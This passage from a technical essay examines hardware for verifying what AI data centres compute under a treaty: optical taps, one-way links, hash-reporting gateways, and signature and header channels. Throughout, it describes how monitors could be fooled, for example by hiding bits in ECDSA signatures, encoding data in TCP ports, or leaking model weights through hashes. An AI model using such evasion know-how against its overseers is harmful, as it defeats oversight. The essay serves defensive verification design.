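| 60:40 | 2.2 / 4.0 | 2.7 / 4.7 |
| 70:30 | 1.5 / 5.2 | 1.9 / 6.0 |
| 80:20 | 1.0 / 7.0 | 1.2 / 7.9 |
| 90:10 | 0.5 / 10.0 | not listed |
| 95:5 | 0.2 / 13.0 | not listed |

The catalogue figures are a manufacturer's ratings, not independent measurements. *40/100G BiDi TAP MODULES*, a data sheet for related modules, lists maximum losses for those modules, excluding losses from external connectors.

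Whether a link can afford a split depends on how much light it has to spare. Take 400G-DR4, a common type of link that carries 400 gigabits a second over up to 500 metres of single-mode fibre. The Ethernet standard allows it to lose 3 dB between transmitter and receiver, or 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light. Cankaya assumes typical losses of 0.35 dB per connector and 0.4 dB per kilometre of fibre. For a 100-metre link that runs through two patch panels, and so has four connectors, a 90:10 split works out like this:

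| Item | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|
| Four connectors | 1.40 |
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 |
| Ideal 90:10 split, main branch | 0.46 |
| Imperfections of the splitter | 0.20 |
| Two splices to fit it | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.20 |

That leaves 0.8 dB, which makes this link marginal, since Cankaya treats 1.5 dB or more as safe and anything below 0.5 dB as infeasible. Running the cable directly, without patch panels, removes two connectors and raises the margin to 1.5 dB. In the summary, Cankaya calls 90:10 and 95:5 splits feasible on single-mode links with or without patch panels, but for 400G-DR4 this is true only if "feasible" includes marginal cases. A 50:50 split would use up the whole budget before any connector losses.

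An average link may also not represent a whole data centre. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which received power varied widely, with a long tail of weak links. Taking another half a decibel from every link would make some of the weak ones fail, and more could fail as their lasers dim with age. Even a brief dropout can interrupt a training job that needs thousands of chips to stay synchronised.

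Diverting a smaller share of the light preserves more of the main signal but leaves the tapped branch with very little. A 400G-DR4 transmitter sends roughly 1 to 2 milliwatts down each fibre, or 0 to +3 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), so a 10 per cent tap delivers −10 to −7 dBm. The best plain receiver that Cankaya found for this speed, a laboratory device from 2024, needs −9.7 dBm. The tapped signal would therefore range from 0.3 dB too weak to 2.7 dB stronger than necessary, depending on the transmitter. Receivers already on the market work down to −12.1 dBm by using avalanche photodiodes, light sensors that multiply the current the light produces. These would work comfortably with a 90:10 split and could often work with 95:5.

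This hardly constrains the link that carries the hashes, because its designers choose the parts. They can use a transmitter built to reach ten kilometres on a link that only crosses a room, and split its beam evenly. The tight budgets matter when someone retrofits splitters to links already in service.

### Keeping the light going one way

A splitter also passes light backwards, so a Prover that receives a copy through the tapped branch could shine light back up that branch towards the Verifier's device. This would let the Prover interfere with a device it is only supposed to monitor. The designs therefore need data diodes, which are links built to carry information in only one direction.

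The simplest device for letting light through in only one direction is an optical isolator. Light first passes through a polariser, which admits only waves that vibrate in one direction, for example vertically. A crystal inside a magnet then rotates the vibration by 45 degrees, and a second polariser, set at that angle, lets the light out. Light coming back enters at 45 degrees, and the crystal rotates it another 45 degrees the same way, because the magnet determines the direction of rotation regardless of which way the light is travelling. The returning light is now horizontal, so the first polariser blocks it. (Most isolators for fibre first separate the light into two polarisations so that they can accept both, but they use the same rotation.) Manufacturers sell isolators to protect lasers from reflections. A typical one lets through about a thousandth of the returning light, so a patient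 opponent with a bright source could still send a faint signal.

Cankaya adds two safeguards for the link that carries the Verifier's challenges into the auditing environment. First, the sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has a light sensor but no laser. Even if the isolator failed completely, the receiving device could not send a signal back, and the sending device could not detect one. Second, the Prover places splitters on both sides of the isolator to check for light going the wrong way. A fused splitter works well here because it has four fibre ends. Light going forward leaves through the two far ends, while light coming back leaves through the two near ends, one of which is otherwise unused. A sensor on that unused end detects light only if some is coming back.

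The Prover's sensor matters because it is hard to guarantee that a receiver contains no light source. A photodiode turns light into current, but some types glow faintly when a circuit forces current through them the other way. A malicious receiver could use this glow to send a signal to an accomplice on the far side of the isolator. The glow would have to be too faint for the Prover's sensor to detect but bright enough for the accomplice, who would also have had to smuggle in a receiver.

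A one-way link cannot carry acknowledgements, so the sender cannot confirm that a message arrived. Designers compensate by using error-correcting codes or sending everything more than once. These workarounds are a nuisance for general traffic but not for short challenges.

### Receiving the bits and sending them afresh

The Prover can receive an exact copy of the light and still miss information in it, because an ordinary receiver reads only brightness. The Verifier's device could send correct hashes while slightly shifting its laser's wavelength, turning the light's polarisation, or changing its phase (the position of the wave's crests). Someone with a suitable instrument at the far end could read a second message from those changes, and the Prover's recomputed hashes would still match.

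Optical-electrical-optical conversion removes the second message. The Prover puts its own gateway in the line. A receiver turns the light into electrical bits, and a new laser, also the Prover's, sends those bits on. The original light ends at the receiver, so whatever was hidden in its wavelength, polarisation or phase ends there too. The gateway can also hold the bits and release them in batches or at random times, so that the timing of the hashes carries no message either. (User traffic has timing problems of its own, which belong with the cleaning of network traffic.)

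Every hash passes through a gateway that the Prover built, and the gateway could replace a hash that would expose a forbidden job. To detect this, Cankaya proposes another splitter after the gateway. One branch goes to the Verifier, and the other returns to the Verifier's device in the data centre. The device compares the hashes it sent with those that left the gateway, so any bit the gateway changed appears as a mismatch. Isolators stop anyone from sending light back through either branch.

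The Prover trusts its own gateway to strip out hidden signals, and the Verifier trusts its own device to detect changes. Neither has to trust the other's electronics, and the only parts they share are glass and magnets. Conversion does not remove messages encoded in the bits themselves, so the Prover has to catch those by recomputing the hashes. It also covers only the fibre, so the building has to contain radio signals and small fluctuations on the power line, which can carry information out of the same device.

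Cankaya's team has so far only simulated the gateway's parts in Python, which can test the logic but not real lasers and glass.

### How far "trust in physics" goes

Cankaya claims that verification needs no mutually trusted chips, "Only trust in physics and basic cryptography." The physics is not in doubt, but verification also depends on the optical parts installed in the data centre. These are manufactured to work at certain wavelengths, temperatures and brightnesses, and an opponent can operate them outside those limits.

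The best evidence of what happens then comes from research on quantum key distribution, in which two parties use very faint light to agree on a secret key. Quantum mechanics guarantees that an eavesdropper will disturb the light, but only if the equipment behaves as the security proof assumes, so physicists have spent about two decades attacking the equipment. They found that a fused splitter's splitting ratio can change drastically with wavelength, enough for an attacker to choose which detector receives the light by changing the light's colour. Isolators also work well only near their design wavelength, because the crystal inside rotates the polarisation of other wavelengths by the wrong angle. Strong laser light can weaken an isolator, sometimes permanently, and a nearby magnet can disturb the magnetic field it relies on.

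The splitter attack matters most because the scheme depends on both branches carrying the same signal. Suppose the Prover's gateway contains two lasers of different colours, and the splitter sends nearly all the light of the first colour back to the Verifier's checking device and nearly all the light of the second to the Verifier outside. The gateway could then send true hashes in the first colour and false ones in the second. Each receiver would read a clean signal, because an ordinary light sensor responds to both colours, and the Verifier's device would report no change.

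Filters largely defeat this attack. The Verifier can put a narrow filter in front of each of its two receivers, so that both respond only to the agreed colour, for which the splitter has one known ratio. The Verifier can supply these filters itself, so they require no new trust. No filter blocks other colours completely, so an attacker could try a much brighter laser, but a simple power meter on the line would expose the extra light. The parties can also measure each splitter over a wide range of wavelengths before installing it, and reject any whose ratio varies too much.

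Conversion deals with the same attack in the other direction. If the Verifier's device sends two colours of light, both end at the Prover's receiver, and only bits the Prover has read go further. The Prover therefore does not rely on a splitter to learn what leaves the building.

Laser damage to isolators should concern treaty inspectors less than it concerns cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper controls the whole length of fibre between two cities and can attach a laser of several watts. A data-centre transmitter emits a milliwatt or two, and a hidden laser a thousand times stronger would need power and cooling in a guarded room. Two isolators in series give some protection if one weakens. A nearby magnet is a more realistic threat because it is small and needs no power, so guards would have to control what people carry near the equipment.

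Nobody has yet run these attacks against the arrangement that Cankaya proposes, so the answers above rest on reasoning alone. Even so, the optical parts are easier to check than processors. An inspector can describe a splitter or isolator almost completely with a few curves showing how much light goes where at each wavelength and brightness, while a processor has more possible states than anyone could test. "Trust in physics" therefore means trust in those measurements and in the guards who make sure that nobody swaps the part afterwards.

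### Which links a splitter can tap today

The loss of light hardly matters at the edge of the data centre, where there is much less traffic than inside and the planned gateway resends every message with a fresh laser. Inside, the chips exchange so much data so quickly that stopping and resending it would slow the work. A passive splitter avoids this delay, so it is the natural choice on links that can tolerate the loss of light.

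Single-mode fibre, with a core about 9 micrometres wide, is the most promising option. Today's 400G-DR4 links send about 53 billion pulses a second (53 gigabaud, or GBaud) on each of four parallel fibres, and the budgets worked out above apply to them. Corning, a large maker of optical fibre, already has tap modules for 400-gigabit links. *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, by Crook and Carpenter, covers both DR4 and FR4, a type that sends four colours down one fibre. FR4 needs fewer splitters, but each must divide all four colours equally, and one narrow filter cannot protect them all.

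The next generation runs at about 112 GBaud, and shorter pulses need more light. The best plain receiver Cankaya found at that speed requires −4.8 dBm, so a 10 per cent tap falls 2 to 5 dB short. Cankaya thinks an amplifier will probably be needed. Amplifiers add noise, so it is an open question whether the signal would still be readable.

Other kinds of link are worse:

- Multimode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide, in which light takes many paths at once. It is cheap and common over short distances, but only a 95:5 split with direct cabling would leave the main signal intact. The tapped branch would then be too weak, and no suitable amplifier exists for its wavelength.
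- Google's TPU pods, large groups of the company's own AI chips, send light both ways along the same fibre and route it through optical switches that already use up much of the budget. A pod can hold more than 9,000 chips, enough for a leading training run that never crosses a tap outside the pod.
- Copper cables, which connect chips within a rack, carry no light to split. A tap would have to rebuild the electrical signal with a complex processor, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture one.

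Owners can replace multimode parts with single-mode ones. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1 per cent to the cost of a data centre if specified at purchase, and about 1 per cent as a full retrofit. The industry is already moving to single-mode fibre. However, copper links are becoming more common, because each new generation of racks places more chips close enough together to connect by copper.

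Even where splitting works, recording all the traffic is infeasible, because a group of 256 chips can exchange over 200 terabits a second with other groups. Cankaya would put a splitter on each of those links and feed the tapped branches into an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a recorder. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent of the group's price. But an optical switch, unlike a splitter, needs electronics to control it. Whoever controls those electronics decides what the recorder receives, so the switch reintroduces the problem of trust.

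The switch is also the part in shortest supply. Cankaya estimates that a world stock equivalent to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips would need about 125 million splitters, which the industry could plausibly make, and about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 switches in 2023, and one forecast for 2029 is just over 50,000.

According to Cankaya, *Network Tapping for AI Verification: A Technical Assessment*, by the British hardware engineering company Amodo Design, compares ways of tapping, with a focus on light budgets, reliability and delay. Cankaya lists passive splitting at 53 to 112 GBaud under realistic conditions as a question that Amodo is still investigating, so the budgets for today's links rest on standards, data sheets and results for separate components. Measurements from a busy AI cluster with splitters in place are still needed to show how many more errors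 occur on the main branch and whether the tapped branch is readable. A DR4 tap must also collect the data from all four fibres and put them back in order, which Cankaya counts among the unsolved problems. If these tests go badly, taps inside the data centre will take longer and cost more, and early verification will have to rely on the traffic at the data centre's edge.

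## A tap that reads everything and reports only hashes

Splitters can give two parties the same signal, but somebody's processor still has to read the traffic and hash it. Part III of Cankaya's series on misreporting requires a "mutually trusted tap" to do this on the Prover's side. The Secure Gateway Device is meant to achieve the same result with boxes that only one party trusts. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Verifier's processor does the hashing, and the Prover can check every bit that processor sends out.

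### The route of one packet

Networks carry data in packets. Each packet starts with headers, which contain addresses and sequence numbers, followed by a piece of content called the payload. On the Ethernet links that most data centres use, each packet travels inside a frame.

A user's question arrives at the data centre in encrypted packets. The Prover's gateway decrypts them and would normally send them over the internal network to the server that runs the model. Cankaya and colleagues put their device between the gateway and the internal network.

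At this point the device reads plain text, which the Prover can later match to conversations in its files. Outside the gateway, the same answer would look different in every session because each session is encrypted with fresh random keys. The Verifier also does not need to trust any equipment outside the device, since the device has already recorded whatever passes through that equipment. Guards do have to make sure that nothing leaves the cluster by another route.

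Some data centres also encrypt their internal links. The tap then hashes the encrypted data, and the Prover keeps the session keys so that the auditing environment can decrypt the records later. This does not work if a trusted execution environment creates the keys and hides them from the Prover, which then cannot decrypt its own records. For such cases, Cankaya suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted or having the tap take part in the encrypted session, which would be slower and more complex.

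Inside the device, one unit overwrites the header fields that could carry hidden messages and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule. The hash processor computes one hash for the payloads of a group of frames. It leaves out the headers, since data centres rarely store them and a single lost random value would make the hash impossible to reproduce. The packets then continue to the server, and the answer comes back through the same device.

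| Part | Who supplies it | Who relies on it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypting gateway | Prover | Prover | No check needed, because it is outside the tap |
| Header-cleaning unit | Either party | Both | Both compare its output with random values they generated together |
| Hash processor | Verifier | Verifier | The Prover recomputes every hash |
| Re-timing unit for hashes | Prover | Prover | The Verifier's processor compares what it sent with what left the unit |
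| Splitters and isolators | Either party | Both | Both inspect them |

The device is on the only permitted route between the Prover and its own cluster, so a malicious one could alter answers or insert poisoned examples into training data. To detect this, Cankaya proposes that the Prover put splitters on the line before and after the Verifier's tap and compare the two streams.

A large site would have many such devices. Cankaya and colleagues suggest perhaps one for each group of several thousand chips, so that no single device has to track every connection in the building.

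### Two checks on every hash

The splitters let the Prover recompute every hash from its copy of the traffic, and let the Verifier's processor confirm that the Prover's re-timing unit, which resends the bits at regular intervals, has not changed or dropped any. The hashes must also leave in the same order as the original traffic, or a malicious processor could encode a message in their order.

The designs differ on who records the time. In the essay on network taps, the tap adds a timestamp to each hash. Cankaya's working paper drops these timestamps because nobody can check the last digits of a very precise time, so the tap could use them to leak data. With ten uncheckable bits per timestamp and two million hashes a second, it could leak 20 megabits a second. Instead, both parties record when each hash reaches them.

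As Cankaya and colleagues describe it, the Prover's copy is for detecting leaks, not preventing them. A malicious processor could send 32 bytes of the model's weights in place of a 32-byte hash, and the Verifier might have them before the Prover's comparison failed. If a cluster produces 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, with each token in its own frame and a hash for each frame, the link to the Verifier carries 6.4 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak in under three minutes. With one hash for every hundred frames, it would take just over four hours.

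The Prover would notice, but by then the Verifier would have the model. Since a leading model may be worth more to a rival state than the treaty, the threat of exposure would do little to deter theft.

The re-timing unit could prevent the theft, although the gateway paper does not propose this use. The unit belongs to the Prover and already holds each hash briefly, so it could wait for the comparison and release only the hashes that match. The Verifier's processor then could not send stolen data in the hashes themselves. The wait would be short, provided the Prover's hashing hardware is as fast as the Verifier's.

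### The record behind a hash

Both parties store the hashes. To answer a challenge, the Prover has to find the exact bytes that produced one of them, and the groups of frames do not match the boundaries between conversations.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each group has 150 frames and each frame holds one token. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens. The Prover therefore has to keep an index of which parts of which answers each hash covers. If the Verifier picks the first hash, the Prover must bring both conversations to the auditing environment.

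Larger groups of frames need fewer hashes but make each challenge require more recomputation. At the extremes, the device could hash every frame separately or produce one hash a month, and checking a monthly hash would mean recomputing a month of work.

The Verifier cannot tell from a hash whether it covers a chatbot's answer or a software update. In Cankaya's working paper, the Prover can publish a manifest, a list of labels such as "these hashes are an answer, and those are a file download". The Verifier can use the manifest to choose what to challenge without having to trust it, because the audit shows whether the labels are true.

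The Prover must either store the payloads exactly as they crossed the link or regenerate them bit for bit. An ordinary operating system complicates regeneration because it may divide the same data into different packets each time. According to Cankaya, unpublished research has demonstrated networking software that always divides the same data in the same way.

### When the two sides disagree

Suppose the Prover's unit withholds a hash because it does not match, and the Verifier sees a gap. The Prover accuses the Verifier's processor of trying to smuggle data out, while the Verifier suspects the Prover of hiding an awkward record. A fault in either machine could also be the cause.

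Hashing the payload again later does not settle the dispute, since the Prover could produce a different payload. More hash processors would help, and Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several very simple devices with separate supply chains, all hashing the same traffic. If two out of three agree, investigators know to examine the third first, although two devices with the same hidden flaw would point them to the wrong one.

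The Verifier's processor also cannot easily report that the Prover has changed a hash, because the only fibre out of the building runs through the Prover's re-timing unit. A separate alarm line would let the processor send data out through a channel the Prover does not control. Cankaya lists a sufficiently secure alarm channel among the open questions.

A disagreement can leak information. The Verifier's processor could be built to send a wrong hash whenever some secret bit is 1. Even if the Prover's unit blocks the wrong hash, the Verifier notices that the hash is missing and learns the bit. Cankaya credits the idea to the cryptographers Yen and Joye, who published it in 2000 for devices, such as smart cards, that check a result before releasing it. An attacker who disturbs the card's calculation at the right moment can learn a bit of the secret key just from whether the card still gives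 an answer.

Cankaya proposes an agreed budget for faults, with an investigation if the Verifier's device exceeds it. The working paper counts one bit per fault, which is too low if the device can control when it fails. One missing hash among a million can carry about 20 bits, because its position also conveys information. Thirteen such faults could reveal a 256-bit encryption key but almost none of a model's weights. The Prover could reduce the leak by withholding a whole hour's hashes whenever one is missing. A single failure in a day would then have only 24 possible positions, so it would carry less than five bits.

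### Messages hidden in a signature

Signing the hashes solves part of the alarm problem. A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If the Verifier's processor signs its hashes, any change the Prover makes to a hash invalidates its signature, so the Verifier can detect the change when the hash arrives, without an alarm line.

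Cankaya's working paper calls for signed hashes. It also suggests that the taps could sign a running summary of all the hashes so far, so that the Prover could not drop any without detection. These signatures also protect the hashes on the cable outside the building, where the Verifier may have no equipment to monitor them.

However, signatures can carry hidden messages, which a researcher discovered while working on a treaty. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles spread among 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. The Soviets needed reports with signatures that the Americans could not forge, and the Americans needed to be sure that the reports contained no other information.

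Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, realised that the signatures could contain hidden bits. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, and the Soviet Union could have used the missiles' locations to target them in a first strike. Simmons presented the problem publicly in 1983 as a story about two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that their warden reads. The warden sees only innocent text with a valid signature, but the signature contains the escape plan. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

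Cankaya and colleagues cite Simmons for the idea of a warden who interferes with messages, but they do not discuss hidden messages in signatures. Applying his result to their device is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The Verifier's processor corresponds to the Soviet equipment and the Prover to the Americans.

The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a former American standard, shows how the channel works. To sign a message with hash *h*, the signer picks a fresh secret number *k*, derives a number *r* from it, and computes

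*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*,

where *x* is the secret key and *q* is a fixed prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who knows *x* can rearrange the equation to recover *k*:

*k* = *s*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*.

The signer can therefore use *k* as a message. If the signer encrypts the message first, *k* looks random to anyone without the encryption key. The Verifier supplied the processor and could easily keep a copy of *x*, so it could read these messages, while the Prover would see only valid signatures. Even if the Verifier had no copy of *x*, the signer could try different values of *k* until the signature ended in the desired bits. Hiding ten bits this way would take about a thousand attempts.

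ECDSA, the version in wide use today, has the same weakness and can usually carry about 256 hidden bits per signature. At one signature a second, that is 2.8 megabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take almost a thousand years, but leaking a password or an encryption key would take a second.

The remedy is a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature:

| Scheme | What the signer can choose freely |
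|---|---|
| DSA and ECDSA | The secret number *k* |
| Ed25519 | In practice also *k*: a rule fixes it, but only someone with the secret key can check that the signer followed the rule |
| RSA-PSS | A random value added to the message |
| RSA with a full-domain hash | Nothing, if the key is properly formed |
| BLS | Nothing |

In the full-domain version of RSA, the signer turns the message into a number *h* below a public modulus *N* and computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *N* with a secret exponent *d*. Anyone can use the public exponent *e* to check that *s*^*e* mod *N* equals *h*. With a properly formed key, only one *s* passes this test. A rigged key could allow several, so the Prover would need proof that the key is sound before the processor goes into service. BLS, a signature scheme that uses elliptic curves, also allows only one valid signature for each message.

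A Verifier using one of these schemes could still send a bit by having its processor refuse to sign, but the refusal would count against the fault budget.

### Guessing the text behind a hash

A Verifier could also attack the hashes without tampering with any equipment, by hashing likely preimages and looking for a match.

Chatbots often send each token in its own message, wrapped in a standard template, as soon as the model produces it. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens. If the tap hashed each message separately and the template were predictable, the Verifier could compute the hash of every possible message in advance and read every answer by looking up its hashes.

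Longer groups make this harder. Cankaya and colleagues assume that the attacker has a chip as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner, which computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If each token has *V* possible values, a sequence of *n* tokens has *V*^*n* possibilities. The longest sequence that the chip can search completely in a month is therefore

*n* = log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log *V*.

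For *V* = 200,000, this gives a limit of 3.9 tokens. Real text is less varied because only some tokens make sense in context. If only 1,000 are plausible at each position, the limit rises to 6.9 tokens. The table shows how long one chip would take to try every possibility.

| Tokens under one hash | 200,000 possibilities each | 1,000 possibilities each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 seconds | 5 microseconds |
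| 4 | 93 days | 5 milliseconds |
| 5 | 51,000 years | 5 seconds |
| 7 | Far longer than the age of the universe | 58 days |
| 10 | Far longer than the age of the universe | 160 million years |

More chips make little difference, since a thousand of them would raise the limit by only about half a token for arbitrary text and one token for plausible text. The assumed speed also favors the attacker, because a chip that hashed these longer messages would probably be 10 to 100 times slower than a Bitcoin miner.

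Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing larger groups. They say the problem disappears with 100 frames per hash, even at one token per frame.

Ten tokens looks too few, however. The calculation treats all 1,000 plausible continuations as equally likely, but a Verifier with a good language model would try the most likely sentences first. Suppose the text is so predictable that each token has only four equally likely options. Ten tokens then have about a million possibilities, and the chip would try them all in a few billionths of a second. In a month it could search sequences of 34 tokens. A group of 100 would still be safe on this assumption, but some chatbots repeat a stock refusal word for word, and the Verifier could guess one of any length if it filled a whole group.

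Cankaya and colleagues point out that the template contains other data, such as a timestamp, and that the attack fails if the Verifier does not know this data. The timestamp in their example is in whole seconds, though, and the Verifier knows roughly when each hash arrived, so it has only a few values to try. A long random identifier for each answer would give better protection. But if the cluster chooses the identifier, it can hide messages in it for the Prover's staff outside, which the device is supposed to prevent.

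A better solution may be for the Prover to give the hash processor a secret random number from outside the cluster and store that number with the record. The number would never travel with the answer, so the cluster could not use it to signal. This is the usual way to protect a short commitment, but the gateway paper does not include it.

### How much there is to hash and store

Cankaya and colleagues estimate the load for 100,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. They assume that each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, or 200 million for the whole cluster. The template adds about 200 bytes to each token, so the cluster sends out

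200,000,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second, or 320 gigabits.

Current hardware can easily do that. One hashing circuit on an FPGA handles about 34 gigabits a second, so twelve would handle about 410. Together they would fill about 13 per cent of a mid-range chip that costs roughly $4,000.

The storage bill is larger. Over a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, the Prover would accumulate 1,260 petabytes of records (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing them would take 45,000 disks of 28 terabytes each, which at €500 per disk would cost about €22.5 million. The Verifier would need another 200 petabytes to store one 32-byte hash for every token, or about €3.6 million worth of disks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing the records would cost under 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. Their figure covers one copy on bare disks, without the machines to run them.

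For text, several assumptions make the estimate an upper bound:

- Every chip works at full speed all year.
- Each token travels alone, in its own template and its own frame.
- The Prover stores the whole template every time, although software could rebuild most of it.
- Nobody compresses the data.
- The device computes a separate hash for every frame.

Hashing a hundred frames at a time would cut the Verifier's storage from 200 petabytes to two. If the Prover stored only the tokens, at three bytes each, and could rebuild the rest exactly, the year's answers would fit in about 19 petabytes.

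Traffic across the link could exceed the estimate. In an experiment reported in the essay on network taps, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much output per chip-hour as a language model. The wasteful template covers much of that difference, but perhaps not all. Data centres also move files, software and administrators' commands, and Cankaya found no public figures for their share of traffic at the edge.

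To allow for this, Cankaya priced taps for a site with 200,000 chips and 100 times the expected traffic. They would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers, which would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. But storing a hundred times the smaller cluster's records would require the Prover to buy over €2 billion worth of disks a year. The Prover could afford this only if most of the records were files it already keeps or could regenerate exactly.

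An edge tap carries live traffic, so a breakdown could cost more than the device itself. Cankaya values the output of a group of 256 chips at about $100,000 a day. The essay's own traffic figures imply about $67,000, but even at that rate the losses would soon exceed the price of a spare.

### At the edge or between the servers

A tap at the edge makes it difficult for the Prover to get the results of a secret computation out of the cluster, but it does not detect the computation itself. If the cluster runs an unapproved model and sends its answers to users, the answers pass through the tap, and replay with the approved model should fail to reproduce them.

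Replay also helps account for the chips' time. If the declared work kept the cluster busy all day, the cluster had little capacity left for anything else. This argument is weaker when a cluster is often idle, as most will be at night.

Serving a model suits this method because the work divides into small units. The chips that share one copy of the model exchange a lot of data with each other but need little from other groups. Cankaya's working paper therefore proposes a separate perimeter around each group of a few hundred chips, so that the heavy traffic stays inside and the questions and answers cross it.

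In training, many copies of the model process different parts of the data and regularly combine their gradients, the corrections to the weights that each copy computes. The perimeter may therefore have to surround the whole cluster. A training run can take in data and a few commands, then continue for weeks without sending anything out, so a tap at the edge collects very little evidence of what happened during the run.

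Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) measured traffic between two servers with two AI chips each. Averaged over five minutes, training sent about one gigabyte a second between the servers, while serving a model sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They were testing a cap on bandwidth rather than a tap, and their cluster was tiny and slower than commercial ones. They also calculated that each copy of a large model, DeepSeek-R1, would exchange roughly 100 gigabytes a second during training. That is more than twice the outgoing traffic that Cankaya and colleagues expect from the whole 100,000-chip cluster.

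Nobody could store all the traffic between servers, so taps there would have to sample it. Hashing is also less useful here, because the Prover would have to discard most of the traffic and regenerate it when challenged, and small rounding differences between the two runs would change the hash completely. Cankaya suggests that these taps might store the sampled numbers themselves, which the auditing environment could compare with the regenerated ones, allowing for small differences. The Prover's secret data would then be in the taps as well as in its own protected storage.

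Tapping the links between the chips and their storage is a useful middle option. These links carry training data, the models that the chips load, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Hashes work well for checkpoints because each one is a fixed file that the Prover can keep. The auditing environment could start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the data centre's price, or somewhat more if the owner had to replace fibre. The taps would not reveal secret use of a model that the chips had already loaded for approved work.

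A cheater could make sampling between servers less effective by using a training method that communicates less, and taps on the storage links would then matter more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one such method, DiLoCo, in which each server trains alone for 500 steps before it exchanges corrections with the others. The traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

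### What people have built

The Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues ran at about 39 megabits a second. Their example cluster needs around 8,000 times that speed. The gap comes mostly from using Python, since Google has run network software on ordinary servers at 37 gigabits a second per server.

Many of the parts are already used elsewhere. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, partly because regulators require precise records. This is good evidence that taps can keep up with fast links and produce records reliable enough to use in a dispute. But the exchange owns the devices and can trust them with the data, so it doesn't need a tap that hides the traffic from the tap's supplier.

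According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean built a hardware prototype for AI verification in 2025 and Amodo built one in 2026, both with physical taps. A full demonstration of the mutual check would also need hash processors from two suppliers, the re-timing unit between them, and a team that tries to get secrets past it. Cankaya writes in a working paper that the arrangement still needs engineering validation and hostile testing, and that nobody has yet built the header-cleaning unit directly into FPGA logic.

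A small demonstration would need only two servers, one to run a model and one to check the records, and an FPGA-based gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, where participants compared FPGAs with programmable network cards for such tests. The cards are easier to experiment with, but FPGAs are more secure. According to the report, work on demonstrations is still at a very early stage because it lacks people and money.

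A demonstration at full speed would also show how often two honest hash processors disagree, which the parties need to know to set the fault budget. If the budget is too low, ordinary errors will trigger accusations, and if it is too high, the Verifier's processor can leak short secrets without exceeding it.

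## Shared random numbers and the cleaning of network traffic

The Verifier receives hashes of packet payloads only, so an auditor who opens a record never sees the headers. A forbidden job could therefore send its results out in the headers, where the Prover's staff could read them. To prevent this, the gateway has to clean each header as the packet passes, using random numbers that neither party has chosen.

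### Fields that have to be unpredictable

Most connections use TCP, the protocol that delivers data over the internet complete and in order. The computer that opens a connection picks a source port, a number it uses to match replies to that connection. Each side also picks an initial sequence number, a 32-bit number from which it counts the bytes it sends. Early versions of TCP chose this number predictably, so an attacker elsewhere on the internet could guess it and insert forged data into someone else's connection. Modern versions choose it at random to prevent this.

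A number that looks random can be an encrypted message. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a client outside the data centre uses port 5000 to send a 0 and port 5001 to send a 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this carries 125 bytes a second, or about 10 megabytes a day. When the cluster opens a connection itself, for instance to fetch training data, it typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so each connection can carry almost 15 bits. An initial sequence number can carry 32 bits, or about 345 megabytes a day at the same rate.

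Traffic leaving the cluster is the greater concern. Someone outside can send the cluster a secret instruction in an ordinary prompt, which the gateway does not rewrite. Cleaning the client's port closes a much narrower channel than the prompt. The cluster's answers are harder to abuse because auditors can replay them, so a cheater would try to hide outgoing data in the headers instead.

The gateway could overwrite every free field with zeros, but that would make sequence numbers predictable and expose customers' sessions to hijacking again. If either the Prover or the Verifier supplied random values instead, that party could hide messages in them.

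### Flipping a coin by telephone

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. They agree on a one-way function *f*, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Alice picks a whole number *x* and sends Bob *f*(*x*). Bob guesses whether *x* is odd or even, and Alice then reveals *x*. Bob computes *f*(*x*) to check that she has not switched numbers.

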